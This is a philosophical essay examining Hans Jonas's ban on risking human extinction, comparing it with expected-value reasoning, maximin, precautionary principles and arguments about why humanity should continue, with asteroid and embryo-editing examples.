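Suppose a society must choose between two options. Option A yields a benefit of 100 for certain. Option B yields 1,000 with probability 0.999 and human extinction with probability 0.001. Let L be the loss from extinction, measured on the same scale. The expected value of B is

0.999 × 1,000 − 0.001 × L = 999 − 0.001L.

This is greater than 100 as long as L, the loss from extinction, is below 899,000. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore choose B unless L is larger than that. The table shows how this choice changes with L and with the probability of extinction. Someone who follows either maximin or Jonas would choose A in every row.

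| Loss from extinction (L) | Expected value of B if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Expected value of B if the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 899: choose B | about 1,000: choose B |
| 10 million | −9,001: choose A | about 990: choose B |
| 10 billion | about −10 million: choose A | about −9,000: choose A |

Maximizing expected value can thus require as much caution as Jonas does if the loss is big enough. But it doesn't guarantee caution in advance, because for any finite loss, B is the better bet if the probability of that loss is low enough. Setting L at infinity, as in Pascal's reasoning, would remove this problem, but then every option with any risk of extinction is infinitely bad, and expected value can't rank options that all carry some risk.

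Maximin and Jonas's ban both rule out B, but for different reasons. Suppose the unlucky result of B were a benefit of 90 instead of extinction. Maximin would still require A, since 90 is less than 100, so the society would give up an almost certain 1,000 to avoid a small chance of ending up just 10 worse off. Jonas would not object to B, which makes his ban much easier to defend than maximin.

So far the probability was known, but the priority of the worse prognosis matters when it isn't. Let L be 150,000, and suppose one team of experts says that B is perfectly safe while an equally respected team puts the risk at 1 in 100. B is worth 1,000 on the first forecast and −510 on the second. Someone who gives the teams equal credence averages these to 245 and chooses B, while someone who plans on the worse forecast chooses A.

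This reading of Jonas is moderate because it accepts the pessimists' estimate of 1 in 100. A stronger reading, based on his remark about treating a possible disaster as certain, would raise the probability to 1. The society could still choose B on the moderate reading if the pessimists reported a low enough risk, but never on the stronger one. The stronger reading fits the ban on total stakes but makes it very important which disasters count as possible.

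### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, by the economist John Harsanyi (1975), gives a well-known example against maximin. A New Yorker can keep a tedious, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so maximin requires her to stay.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied that maximin was never meant for such cases. Drawing on conditions Rawls had set out, he thinks maximin is reasonable when the choosers have no reliable information about probabilities, care little for gains above the minimum they can secure, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the alternatives might bring. He adds that the threats must be realistic. The New Yorker's case doesn't qualify, because she has good statistics on air safety and cares a great deal about the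 better job. Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets the conditions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generally criticizes the precautionary principle, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended a version of it for catastrophes. Its mildest form requires regulators to count the full expected harm of an unlikely catastrophe, including the social disruption that would follow. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as people pay extra for insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein would let regulators eliminate the worst case if it is much worse than the worst case under the alternatives and if eliminating it is not extraordinarily burdensome.

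Of Jonas's examples, giving schoolchildren drugs to make them attentive comes closest to meeting these conditions. In the 1970s nobody could estimate the chance that such practices would end in a population incapable of responsibility. That outcome would be intolerable, and schools could teach without the drugs. The example would also satisfy Sunstein's limit on the burden of precautions, because little is lost by going without the drugs.

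The embryo program is a harder case because the geneticists know the odds, so Gardiner's argument for maximin doesn't apply, and because many people care very much about a life without cancer. Gardiner would have to leave it to an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits, while Jonas forbids it outright. The worked example is the same kind of case as long as its probability is known. So Gardiner's conditions support giving the worse prognosis priority where forecasts are poor, but not a ban that holds "whatever the odds."

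Jonas's ecological cases probably meet the condition about probabilities but fit the one about gains least well. Dinneen (2014) notes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that applying the imperative led Jonas to call for austerity. That may mean giving up luxuries in a rich country, but in a poor one it means forgoing growth that would bring clean water and hospitals, and people there do care about gains above what they already have. A regulator following Sunstein would weigh those burdens against the danger, while Jonas's rule doesn't provide for this.

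Scholars also disagree about whether anyone is ever without probabilities. Dupuy traces the dispute to 1921, when John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight separately distinguished risk, which people can measure from observed frequencies, from uncertainty, which they can't. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage argued that a coherent chooser always acts as if she had assigned some probability, even if only a personal one. On Savage's view, Gardiner's condition never strictly holds, and precaution becomes cost-benefit analysis with guessed numbers. Dupuy objects that this treats all uncertainty as a gap in somebody's knowledge, whereas some of it comes from the structure of complex systems and no amount of research would remove it. That is plausible, but it doesn't refute Savage, since a person can bet on an event that is unpredictable in principle. The better objection is the practical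 one that when equally competent experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, a guessed number depends mostly on who guessed it.

### The advantage of the most frightening story

If the worse forecast always takes priority, anyone can win an argument by imagining something worse. An opponent of vaccination could say that a vaccine might sterilise everyone's grandchildren, and no trial could rule this out before those grandchildren grew up. A supporter could reply that without vaccination, a plague might kill everybody. Under the rule, people must then both vaccinate and not vaccinate. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue in just the same way, since the wager works for any religion that threatens an infinite punishment.

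Fear makes this worse because it responds weakly to odds. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was 7 dollars for a 1% chance of the shock and 10 dollars for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing 20 dollars in cash, the answers were 1 dollar and 18 dollars. Vividly imagining the end of humanity, as Jonas advises, helps with discovery, but the fear it produces makes it hard to judge how likely that end is and can get in the way of the decision.

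Jonas anticipated some of this in the passage on momentum, where he gives priority to seriously grounded possibilities of disaster and distinguishes them from mere fantasies of fear. Gardiner also excludes such fantasies by requiring that threats be realistic. So fiction may help people discover what they value, but it can't by itself justify stopping a project.

The Manhattan Project shows how such a distinction can work in practice. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone. He had proposed a physical mechanism, so his colleagues could check it by calculation. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that the reaction would release with the energy that the burning gas would lose as radiation. They found that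 the losses would be greater, so the fire could not spread, though they still thought further work desirable. A grounded forecast of doom is one that people can investigate in this way and abandon if the results are good enough.

But "seriously grounded" brings probability back in, because somebody has to decide how much evidence makes a disaster credible. That decision sets a threshold, even if only implicitly, and Jonas said little about who should make it or how. His rule therefore works best as a second step, after people have used evidence to decide which forecasts deserve attention. The worse prognosis then takes priority among those that remain. This keeps invented disasters from taking priority, but it also means that the rule no longer applies regardless of probability.

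### Dupuy and the catastrophe that people don't believe in

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy accepts much of Jonas's ethics but thinks people usually fear too little. In his view, people often fail to act because they don't believe a catastrophe is coming even when they know it is. He thinks the precautionary principle is based on the mistaken idea that scientific uncertainty is what stops them. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. He also cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

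If disbelief is the obstacle, neither more research nor a rule about weighing forecasts will remove it. Dupuy's remedy is "enlightened doomsaying," in which people picture the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and look back at the present from after it. As Rosenberger summarises the idea, they must believe the disaster is certain, rather than one possibility among many, because only then will they find the resolve to prevent it.

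Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, illustrates this with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only mourners may wear, and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have. When they ask when, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false."

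The carpenter's offer is paradoxical because if people can make the prophecy false by preventing the flood, the flood was never certain. In everyday thinking this causes no trouble, because a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. A radio report of heavy traffic sends some drivers another way, and the jam is then smaller than the report suggested. Dupuy calls this picture, in which the future branches depending on what people do, "occurring time." He thinks it can't make a catastrophe credible, because a disaster on a branch that people may never take doesn't feel real.

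He proposes "projected time," in which there is only one future and it forms a loop with the present. People react to the future they expect, and their reactions produce it. He says French economic planning worked this way after the war, when planners published an image of growth attractive and credible enough for firms to make it come true. A catastrophe can't play the same role, because if the image is frightening enough, people will prevent the event and the image will turn out to be false.

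Dupuy answers this problem by adding the words "barring an accident." The fixed future then contains the catastrophe with a very small probability, ε, and because deterrence might fail with probability ε, it succeeds with probability 1 − ε. If ε were exactly zero, there would be no catastrophe in the future to deter anyone. He compares this to a quantum superposition, in which the disaster and its absence both belong to a single future.

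Dupuy's approach probably does not help move people to act. He began from the claim that people aren't moved by a catastrophe they regard as merely possible, but he ends with one whose probability is tiny. He insists that it is inscribed in the future and not just possible, but a frightened citizen is unlikely to feel the difference. Real certainty could also produce resignation, since people have no reason to build an ark if they are sure the flood will drown it. Anders's carpenter acts because he thinks the prophecy can become false, so he is still reasoning in ordinary branching time. Noah's mourning makes the flood vivid to the carpenter without making it inevitable, which is close to Jonas's advice to call up a feeling that fits the danger.

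### Prophecies that succeed by failing

Jonas wrote that prophecies of doom aim to prevent what they predict, and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The introduction to his symposium paper *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to become a Cassandra in reverse. In the Greek myth, Cassandra's warnings were true and nobody believed them, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings so that they would turn out untrue.

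This makes it hard to judge a prophet by results. If no disaster follows, the warning may have worked or there may never have been any danger. People can sometimes tell which. Before governments acted to protect the ozone layer, chemists had worked out how the gases destroyed ozone, and instruments had measured the damage. Comparing places that heed a warning with places that ignore it also helps.

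There is no second planet to compare with ours when judging the risk of extinction. The historical record is also one-sided, because anyone who looks back on past forecasts of human extinction will find that all of them failed, even if some of the dangers were real and humanity escaped by luck. These failures are therefore only weak evidence against the next forecast and no evidence for it, so people have to judge it beforehand, by the mechanism it describes and the evidence for that mechanism.

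## Why must there be human beings at all?

Jonas's ban on staking humanity's existence and his rule on forecasts both assume that humanity ought to exist. Tiarsmith finds three separate attempts to prove this assumption in Jonas's writings.

Jonas's earliest attempt at an answer comes from an essay on economics. He argued that economies exist because people need food and shelter and have children to provide for, so an economy that makes its own continuation impossible fails by its own standard. Tiarsmith replies that care for descendants isn't part of what makes an economy. If twenty other male sailors had washed ashore with Robinson Crusoe, they could have divided up the island and traded, though none of them would ever have had a child there. Jonas's most ambitious attempt is in the book, and a late lecture gives a shorter version that starts from responsibility itself.

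### Purposes in nature

Jonas thought modern science had left ethics without a foundation. Descartes divided the world into mind and mechanical matter, so human beings kept a special worth while the rest of nature lost it. Darwin then put human beings back into nature. If nature contains no value and people are just part of nature, value can come only from what people happen to want. Jonas didn't see how a rule could bind people who could cancel it whenever they wanted something else.

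He therefore looked for value in nature, and he began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, an organism lasts only by constantly taking in new matter and expelling the old, so after a while it consists of different matter but is still the same organism. It doesn't depend on any particular portion of matter, but it dies if it stops finding more. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom," a phrase quoted in Chernilo's *Responsibility*. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has an end of its own, staying alive, and that survival mattered to organisms long before there were human beings to value anything.

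Having a purpose in this sense is different from serving one. A clock serves to tell the time, but that purpose belongs to the clockmaker. A court of law is also a human creation, yet Jonas thought it has its own purpose, because the judges who make it up are trying to do justice. An organism also has its own purpose.

This shows at most that organisms value things. To show that something really is valuable, Jonas claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, even though a particular purpose may be bad. He treated this as an axiom, but thought anyone who denied it would end up in a paradox. For example, followers of the doctrine of nirvana seek release from all purposes, which is itself a purpose.

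This isn't much of a paradox. An insomniac aims to fall asleep, and if she succeeds she will have no aims until morning. Someone can just as consistently aim at a permanent state without aims and think it better than the alternative.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs another of Jonas's arguments for the same conclusion. Only a world with something in it can contain value. Such a world can also contain the opposite of value, but Jonas held that the possibility of either already makes existence absolutely preferable to nothingness. He needed a further argument for this step, just as the chance of winning or losing at a casino doesn't by itself make going in better than staying out.

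### The newborn child

Suppose Jonas is right that the capacity for purposes is good in itself. He thought that anything good in this way, independently of what anyone desires or chooses, has a claim to exist. Its "being possible entails the demand for its being or becoming actual." This "ought to be" doesn't yet oblige anyone to act. It becomes an "ought to do" when the good thing is vulnerable and comes within the power of someone who can recognise its claim. Jonas thought that people had a duty to stop killing the great whales, because the whales' survival depended on human restraint. As Tiarsmith reads him, he wasn't committed to saying that people must rescue every species losing out to its natural competitors.

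As far as Jonas knew, only human beings can recognise such claims. A fox can't spare a hen for the hen's sake, so nobody blames it for killing her. People can put their own interests aside or refuse to, so they can be moral or immoral.

Jonas's model case is a newborn child. He wrote that the child's mere breathing addresses an "ought" to the people nearby, namely to take care of it. A baby soon dies without care, and it is entirely in other people's power. "Look and you know," Jonas wrote. On his account, seeing the baby's condition properly includes seeing that one must help, rather than recording a fact and then adding a moral judgment from somewhere else. If he is right, at least one fact already contains an "ought."

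*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility when faced with a newborn, and that even one such person would mean Jonas's theory isn't universally valid. This standard is too strict, since red and green are different colors even though some people can't tell them apart. But anyone who doubts that difference can measure the wavelengths, whereas there is no agreed way to check a basic moral intuition. Jonas's late lecture has the same weakness, because it relies on the intuition that responsibility has a special value. Tiarsmith points out that nobody can refute a person who says he doesn't share that intuition.

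Another problem is that a newborn's need for milk supports a duty to look after children but doesn't by itself support a duty to have any, because nobody needs to be conceived. Jonas responded by turning from the child who needs care to the adult who can give it. Responsibility can exist only if there are beings able to bear it, and human beings are the only ones we know of. He therefore called the possibility of responsibility the first of all objects of responsibility. In the late lecture he said more directly that anyone who has responsibility must make it possible for others to have it later.

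This also helps with the worry that the argument proves too much. Every organism has purposes, so every organism within someone's power seems to have a claim on that person, and a patient who takes antibiotics violates billions of them. Jonas suggested ranking beings by how developed their purposes are, with human beings, who can choose their ends, at the top. Most people would accept that ranking, but it depends on the special worth of freedom and responsibility, and we can't derive that worth from metabolism, which people share with bacteria.

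### A duty owed to nobody in particular

Jonas's approach has an advantage over theories that base duties to the future on the rights of future people. He accepted that people who don't exist have no rights. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), pointed out a further difficulty, that present choices determine which people will exist. Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up. The choice affects where people work, whom they marry and when they conceive their children. After a century or two, nobody in the country would have existed under the other policy. People who inherit a depleted land can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived.

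These puzzles arise only if a duty to the future must be owed to particular future people. Jonas wrote that his imperative makes us responsible to "the Idea of Man" and, strictly speaking, not to future individuals. On his view, there must be people capable of responsibility, whoever they turn out to be. The drawback is that his duty gives little guidance on how much the country should conserve, provided that people survive there and remain capable of responsibility.

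The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complained in a 1983 review that the idea of man was unclear. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* answers that it means a being that exists as a bearer of responsibility. This is clear enough. A duty to an idea still sounds strange, but less so when we consider that other duties aren't owed to anyone either. For example, it is wrong to burn the only copy of a great poem by a long-dead author, even if doing so wrongs nobody.

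A duty to keep humanity going also seems to conflict with the freedom not to have children. Tiarsmith cites Tim Mulgan, who counts it as a decisive intuition that reproduction is morally optional. Tiarsmith concedes that if humanity must continue, some people must reproduce, but with the world's population at its present size, no particular person is obliged to. Similarly, a village may have a duty to keep up a volunteer fire brigade, while each villager is free to decline as long as enough others join.

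### Can a fact about nature be a reason?

In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Jonas replied that the step is impossible only if we assume that nature contains no value. That assumption is itself metaphysical, and Jonas thought organisms were a counterexample to it.

Tiarsmith thinks this reply fails and cites Vittorio Hösle's *Ontology and Ethics in Hans Jonas* (2001) for the reason. Nature makes both good and evil actions possible, so it can't help us tell them apart, even if it is full of purposes, since a murderer has purposes too. And if the capacity for purposes is merely a requirement for every action, good or bad, it looks useful for ethics without being good in itself.

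Jonas has a partial answer. He granted that particular purposes can be evil, and he wasn't trying to work out from biology which actions are right. He wanted to establish only that beings who can choose between good and evil should go on existing, which doesn't require a test for telling the two apart. So the objection shows that his axiom needs support, but not that his conclusion is of the wrong kind. People who want to preserve literacy, which makes both poetry and libel possible, think that the poetry is worth the libel. Jonas would need a similar judgment about human freedom, but he tried to do without one.

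Jonas also believed that only something outside the human will could give moral rules their authority. Tiarsmith replies that this leads to a regress, because we can then ask what gives nature its authority. Jonas answered that only someone who appeals to a realm beyond nature can challenge nature's verdict. In effect, he treated nature as the source of its own authority. Tiarsmith reasonably asks why ethics couldn't be the source of its own authority too, without any appeal to nature.

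### If others could be responsible too

Jonas's argument protects human beings because they are the only known bearers of responsibility. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* calls this a possible "dogmatic humanism," since he doesn't explain why no other living thing could be free of its private interests. Tiarsmith raises a more damaging possibility. Human beings evolved the capacity to choose their ends, so another species could evolve it as well, on Earth or elsewhere. Responsibility would then survive the end of humanity, and people would no longer be indispensable to it. (AI systems, as possible successors, raise the same question.)

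Jonas could reply that people should act on what they know, and that it would be reckless to end humanity in the hope that someone else will appear. That is a good answer for now, but it makes the duty to preserve humanity depend on a fact about the universe that could change, which is an awkward basis for an absolute prohibition.

### What moral argument takes for granted

Tiarsmith rejects all three of Jonas's attempts but thinks he can repair the conclusion. He starts from Jan Narveson's paper *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson held that morality requires people to keep their promises, but not to make as many promises as possible just to have more to keep. He thought no moral view obliges us to create duties for ourselves. Since there are no duties without people, he concluded that whether humanity continues is a matter of preference.

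Tiarsmith replies that this undermines morality. Without human beings, or beings much like them, there is no morality, so someone who doesn't care whether such beings exist doesn't care whether morality continues. But nobody can consistently say that a moral principle is binding and that its continued existence is a matter of taste. So if there are any duties, one of them must be to preserve the conditions of duty. Tiarsmith states this as a new imperative: act so that the effects of what you do are compatible with the permanence of ethics.

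This version doesn't need Jonas's metaphysics. It also handles the problem of other responsible beings, because Tiarsmith holds that each instance of ethical conduct is valuable and that, wherever people find such conduct, they must not destroy the conditions for it. He admits that he assumes an objective ethics without proving that there is one. His version is meant for people who accept moral duties but don't think the survival of humanity is among them, and it can't persuade a nihilist.

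Narveson could still reply that a rule can be valid without anyone having to ensure that it will always apply to somebody. The rule that drivers must stop at red lights binds every driver, and it would be no less valid if people gave up driving. Promise-keeping seems to work the same way. Tiarsmith needs the stronger premise that ethical conduct is valuable in itself, so that the world is worse without it. Some moral theories include this premise, but on others morality is a way for people to avoid wronging one another, and a world without people contains no wrongs. So Tiarsmith doesn't quite show that every valid ethics includes the duty to preserve humanity.

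The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel proposed a similar foundation. His discourse ethics, published in *Transformation der Philosophie* (1973), holds that anyone who argues seriously already accepts certain norms, such as treating others as equal partners who may object, and relies on these norms even when arguing against them. Apel inferred that people must secure the survival of humanity as the real community in which argument takes place, and must bring that community closer to an ideal one where only the better argument counts. He complained that Jonas kept only the first duty. The philosopher Dietrich Böhler and his colleagues in Berlin developed this approach in discussion with Jonas, and according to *Responsibility to Others in the Future* they repeatedly questioned whether Jonas's foundation was universally valid.

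Discourse ethics works very well against people who would end humanity over the objections of others. They can't justify their plan to everyone it affects, and carrying it out would silence their critics for good. It works less well if everyone agrees. A mathematician who publishes a proof claims that it would withstand any competent reader's scrutiny, but she doesn't promise that there will be readers in a thousand years. Similarly, someone who argues that it's permissible for humanity to end must answer any objection that comes up, but it's hard to see why he must also ensure that there will always be someone to raise one.

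But he does have to admit that he might be mistaken. If humanity continues and that turns out to be the wrong decision, later people can correct it, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct a mistake. This is a serious reason to keep the community of argument alive, and it requires no view about purposes in nature.

### Valuing humanity without metaphysics

More recent philosophers have mostly asked what would make extinction bad. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the deaths can't be the whole answer. Billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and too early, and the difference is that others will outlive them.

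On one common view, humanity's survival matters because the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) contrasts this with the view that humanity itself has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake and not only for what it produces. The right response to something of final value is often to sustain it. For example, someone who loves a language wants it to survive, but doesn't conclude that it should have as many speakers as possible.

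Frick's alternative appeals to people who think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. John Broome showed that this view is hard to maintain. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with a slightly better one. If adding the child left the world exactly as good as before in both cases, the two outcomes would be equally good, but the second is clearly better. So "neither better nor worse" must mean something less definite than "equally good." But then a change that harms existing people while adding new ones may also count as neither better nor worse, even though the harm is real. Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out the harm. Frick discusses the objection, and the final value of humanity doesn't depend on counting lives in this way.

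His view is close to Jonas's in spirit, and it needs only the judgment that humanity is worth preserving, which many people already make. But the essay *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick leaves open what has to survive. It suggests that most people, when pressed, don't mean just all the living humans by ‘humanity’. They seem to mean something more like a corporate entity that is independent of its members. If so, the loss of institutions, memory or culture might count as the end of humanity even while people were still having children.

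Samuel Scheffler begins from what people care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for twenty-five years. Nobody in that world dies early, yet Scheffler thinks most people would fall into apathy and despair. There would be little point in starting long-term research on cancer, and he suspects that even reading and art would lose some of their appeal. Yet people now live cheerfully enough knowing that everyone alive today will die. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

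Harry Frankfurt replied in the same volume that music, friendship and the relief of pain would be worth having even if humanity were about to end. He is surely right about some of these, but Scheffler's argument needs only that a good deal would be lost. The greater limitation is that Scheffler's reasons depend on the attachments of living people, who might come to care less. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, arising from the projects and attachments of the final few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons will probably come to favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. If he is right, the duty to preserve humanity could one day cease to hold from an impartial point of view.

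Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, accepts even less. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilization would disappear, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She is a contractualist, so she counts an act as wrong only if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. People who never exist can't reject anything, and the loss of civilization isn't in itself a complaint that any person has. That leaves only the pain, death and trauma of existing people as reasons for thinking extinction wrong.

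In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object that Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing and have no claim to exist. Jonas made the same assumption. If it is false, extinction could wrong an enormous number of people, but it would then be hard to explain why couples who decide against having a child don't wrong the child they could have had.

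Finneron-Burns's view strongly protects the living but offers almost no support for Jonas's premise where it matters most. If everyone freely decided to have no more children and the last generation lived contentedly, she thinks nobody would have done anything wrong. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, would classify this as an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad. Frick and Jonas think extinction involves a further loss. The remaining position in Torres's classification is that extinction would be better.

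### The case against going on

The South African philosopher David Benatar defends that position in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because pain and pleasure aren't symmetrical:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | bad | its absence is good |
| Pleasure | good | its absence is not bad |

A person who exists experiences pleasure, which is good, and pain, which is bad. If she had never existed, the absence of her pain would have been good, but the absence of her pleasure wouldn't have been bad, because nobody would have been there to miss it. So never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

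Benatar supports the asymmetry with judgments that many people share. It seems wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in agony, yet nobody has a duty to conceive a happy one. We feel sorry for people who suffer in distant countries, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. He also thinks most lives contain much more suffering than the people living them notice. He concludes that humanity should gradually die out by ceasing to have children.

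His asymmetry is open to doubt. If the absence of pleasure isn't bad because nobody exists to miss it, then by the same reasoning the absence of pain isn't good, because nobody exists to be relieved. And people may think there is no duty to have happy children simply because pregnancy and parenthood demand so much. The argument also implies that a blissful life with a single pinprick is a harm to the person who lives it, which most people would take as a sign that the argument is flawed.

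But one of Benatar's challenges to Jonas survives these objections. Every new generation will include people whose lives are terrible, and nobody can say beforehand who they will be. He compares having children to playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at somebody else. Jonas's own rule allows staking everything only to avert an evil, and an unconceived child faces no evil that conception would avert. Jonas treated the risks of ordinary procreation as part of the unavoidable guilt of acting. But those risks are unavoidable only if there must be human beings, which Benatar denies.

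Jonas can consistently reply that the duty to continue the human race doesn't depend on how happy later people will be, but this means that some people will suffer horribly so that there can be responsibility in the world. A defender of humanity who wants to avoid this conclusion has to argue that most lives are good for the people who live them, and Jonas didn't want his imperative to depend on such an argument.

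### A ban or a weighty reason?

Jonas needed a foundation strong enough for an absolute ban. The program of editing embryos against cancer, with its one in ten thousand chance of eventual sterility, is a good test because it would kill nobody. If humanity has final value, as Frick thinks, this chance counts heavily against the program but doesn't rule it out. People who love a cathedral may still hold a candlelit service in it despite the risk of fire. Alongside Frick, Mogensen mentions G. A. Cohen, who argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. That fits Jonas's distrust of meliorism, but Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can outweigh this reason.

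Scheffler would count the despair of a last generation against the program, and Finneron-Burns would count it as a trauma. Both would have to weigh it, at those odds, against millions of deaths from cancer, and they might well approve of the program. Benatar would also consider the despair bad, but not the sterility itself. He still thinks killing people who want to live is wrong, so even he would oppose most of the gambles that people fear.

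An absolute ban therefore has to come from a theory that treats humanity as the condition of all duties rather than as one valuable thing among others. Jonas, Tiarsmith and Apel each offer such a theory. If one of them is right, no other duty can justify ending humanity, since all duties would end with humanity.

Even then, "never risk" doesn't follow from "never destroy." A firefighter has to be alive to do her duty, yet she may risk her life to do it, so the condition of a duty doesn't always outrank the duty. Nobody could take over from humanity as another firefighter could take over from her. This is a good reason to demand much better odds, but it doesn't show that no odds could ever be good enough. Jonas can reach that conclusion only by adding his argument that nobody may gamble a whole for a part, and applying it even to very small risks.

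## Can a rule against every such risk be obeyed?

Jonas wrote that annihilation is never a permissible risk, however improbable. Tiarsmith takes this to mean that people must not do anything with any chance of ending humanity. But almost everything has some chance of doing so. A trade agreement might lead to a quarrel that ends in nuclear war. A new road might carry an unknown virus out of a remote valley. These stories are far-fetched, but nobody can show that their probability is zero, so people who follow this rule can't ignore them.

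Giving up modern technology would also put humanity's existence at risk. Tiarsmith points out that only abolishing it would eliminate the risk from it, but that people would then lose the means of stopping an approaching asteroid. If the rule covers omissions, which Jonas counted as a kind of action, it forbids both using modern technology and giving it up.

People can obey ordinary prohibitions, such as "never torture anyone" and "never commit perjury", at the same time, if necessary by staying at home. But humanity faces some risk of extinction whatever people do, so no one can obey a literal ban on every such risk. If people can only have duties they are able to fulfil, as is usually assumed, the literal ban isn't a duty.

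The philosopher Neil Manson made a related criticism in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He found that the many versions of the principle share a structure. If the harm an activity might do is bad enough (the damage condition), and the evidence that it might do that harm is good enough (the knowledge condition), people should apply a remedy, such as a ban. In the version Manson called the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and a bare possibility counts as enough evidence. But the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. If a bare possibility is enough to justify banning fossil fuels, it is also enough to justify forbidding that ban, because fuel shortages might start a world war. Manson's criticism doesn't apply to versions that require real evidence.

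Tiarsmith still thinks the duty to preserve humanity has content. He thinks it includes a duty to find out which actions are dangerous, and he takes up Jonas's proposal for a "comparative futurology" that would model the long-term effects of different policies. American law already requires some environmental assessment of federal projects, but Tiarsmith wants assessments to look more than twenty-five years ahead and use data from the whole world. He expects complaints about delay, and replies that builders now finish in a few years what used to take generations, so they can spare some of the time saved. Where uncertainty remains, he wants people to give more weight to the pessimistic forecast. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fully answer his own objection, because people can also make a pessimistic forecast about the asteroid.

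### When both options are dangerous

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A space agency could push it aside with nuclear explosives. That would remove the original danger, but the explosion would have a 0.1% chance of breaking up the asteroid and sending a large piece toward the Earth, which would also kill everyone. So the risk of extinction is 0.1% if the agency acts and 0.2% if it doesn't.

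Maximin doesn't rank either option above the other, because the worst outcome is the same for both. Some versions of maximin break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Here that comparison favors doing nothing, because if humanity survives, it is better off not having paid for an expensive mission. An agency following one of these versions would therefore accept double the risk of extinction to save the cost of the mission.

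A literal ban forbids both options. Minimizing the probability of extinction favors the mission, and most people would probably agree. But a rule to minimize that probability isn't absolute, since it permits the agency to take a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone.

Jonas's emergency exception doesn't settle the matter either. When the only remedy for a worldwide infection was itself dangerous, it seemed that "never" should mean "never, unless humanity would otherwise be lost." But in the asteroid case, humanity will very probably survive if the agency does nothing, so the exception doesn't apply. Widening it to cover any chance that humanity would otherwise be lost would make it apply always, because there is always some chance of that. The mission is justified because it is less dangerous than doing nothing.

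Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described a real version of this problem in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994). Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it, and they warned that misuse might be a greater danger than the asteroids.

### What it would cost to make the rule workable

One possible repair is to count only dangers for which somebody can describe a mechanism. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider the worry that their call for caution would prohibit even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of any plausible way in which this could destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do it, and the two risks cancel out.

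This repair removes most of the far-fetched stories, but it leaves people unprotected against mechanisms they haven't discovered. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which was expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons but yielded 15, because the designers' model had neglected lithium-7's contribution. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Requiring a known mechanism also fits badly with Jonas's advice to be most vigilant at the beginning of a technical development, when people know least about how it could go wrong. The requirement doesn't help the space agency either, since both of its dangers have known mechanisms.

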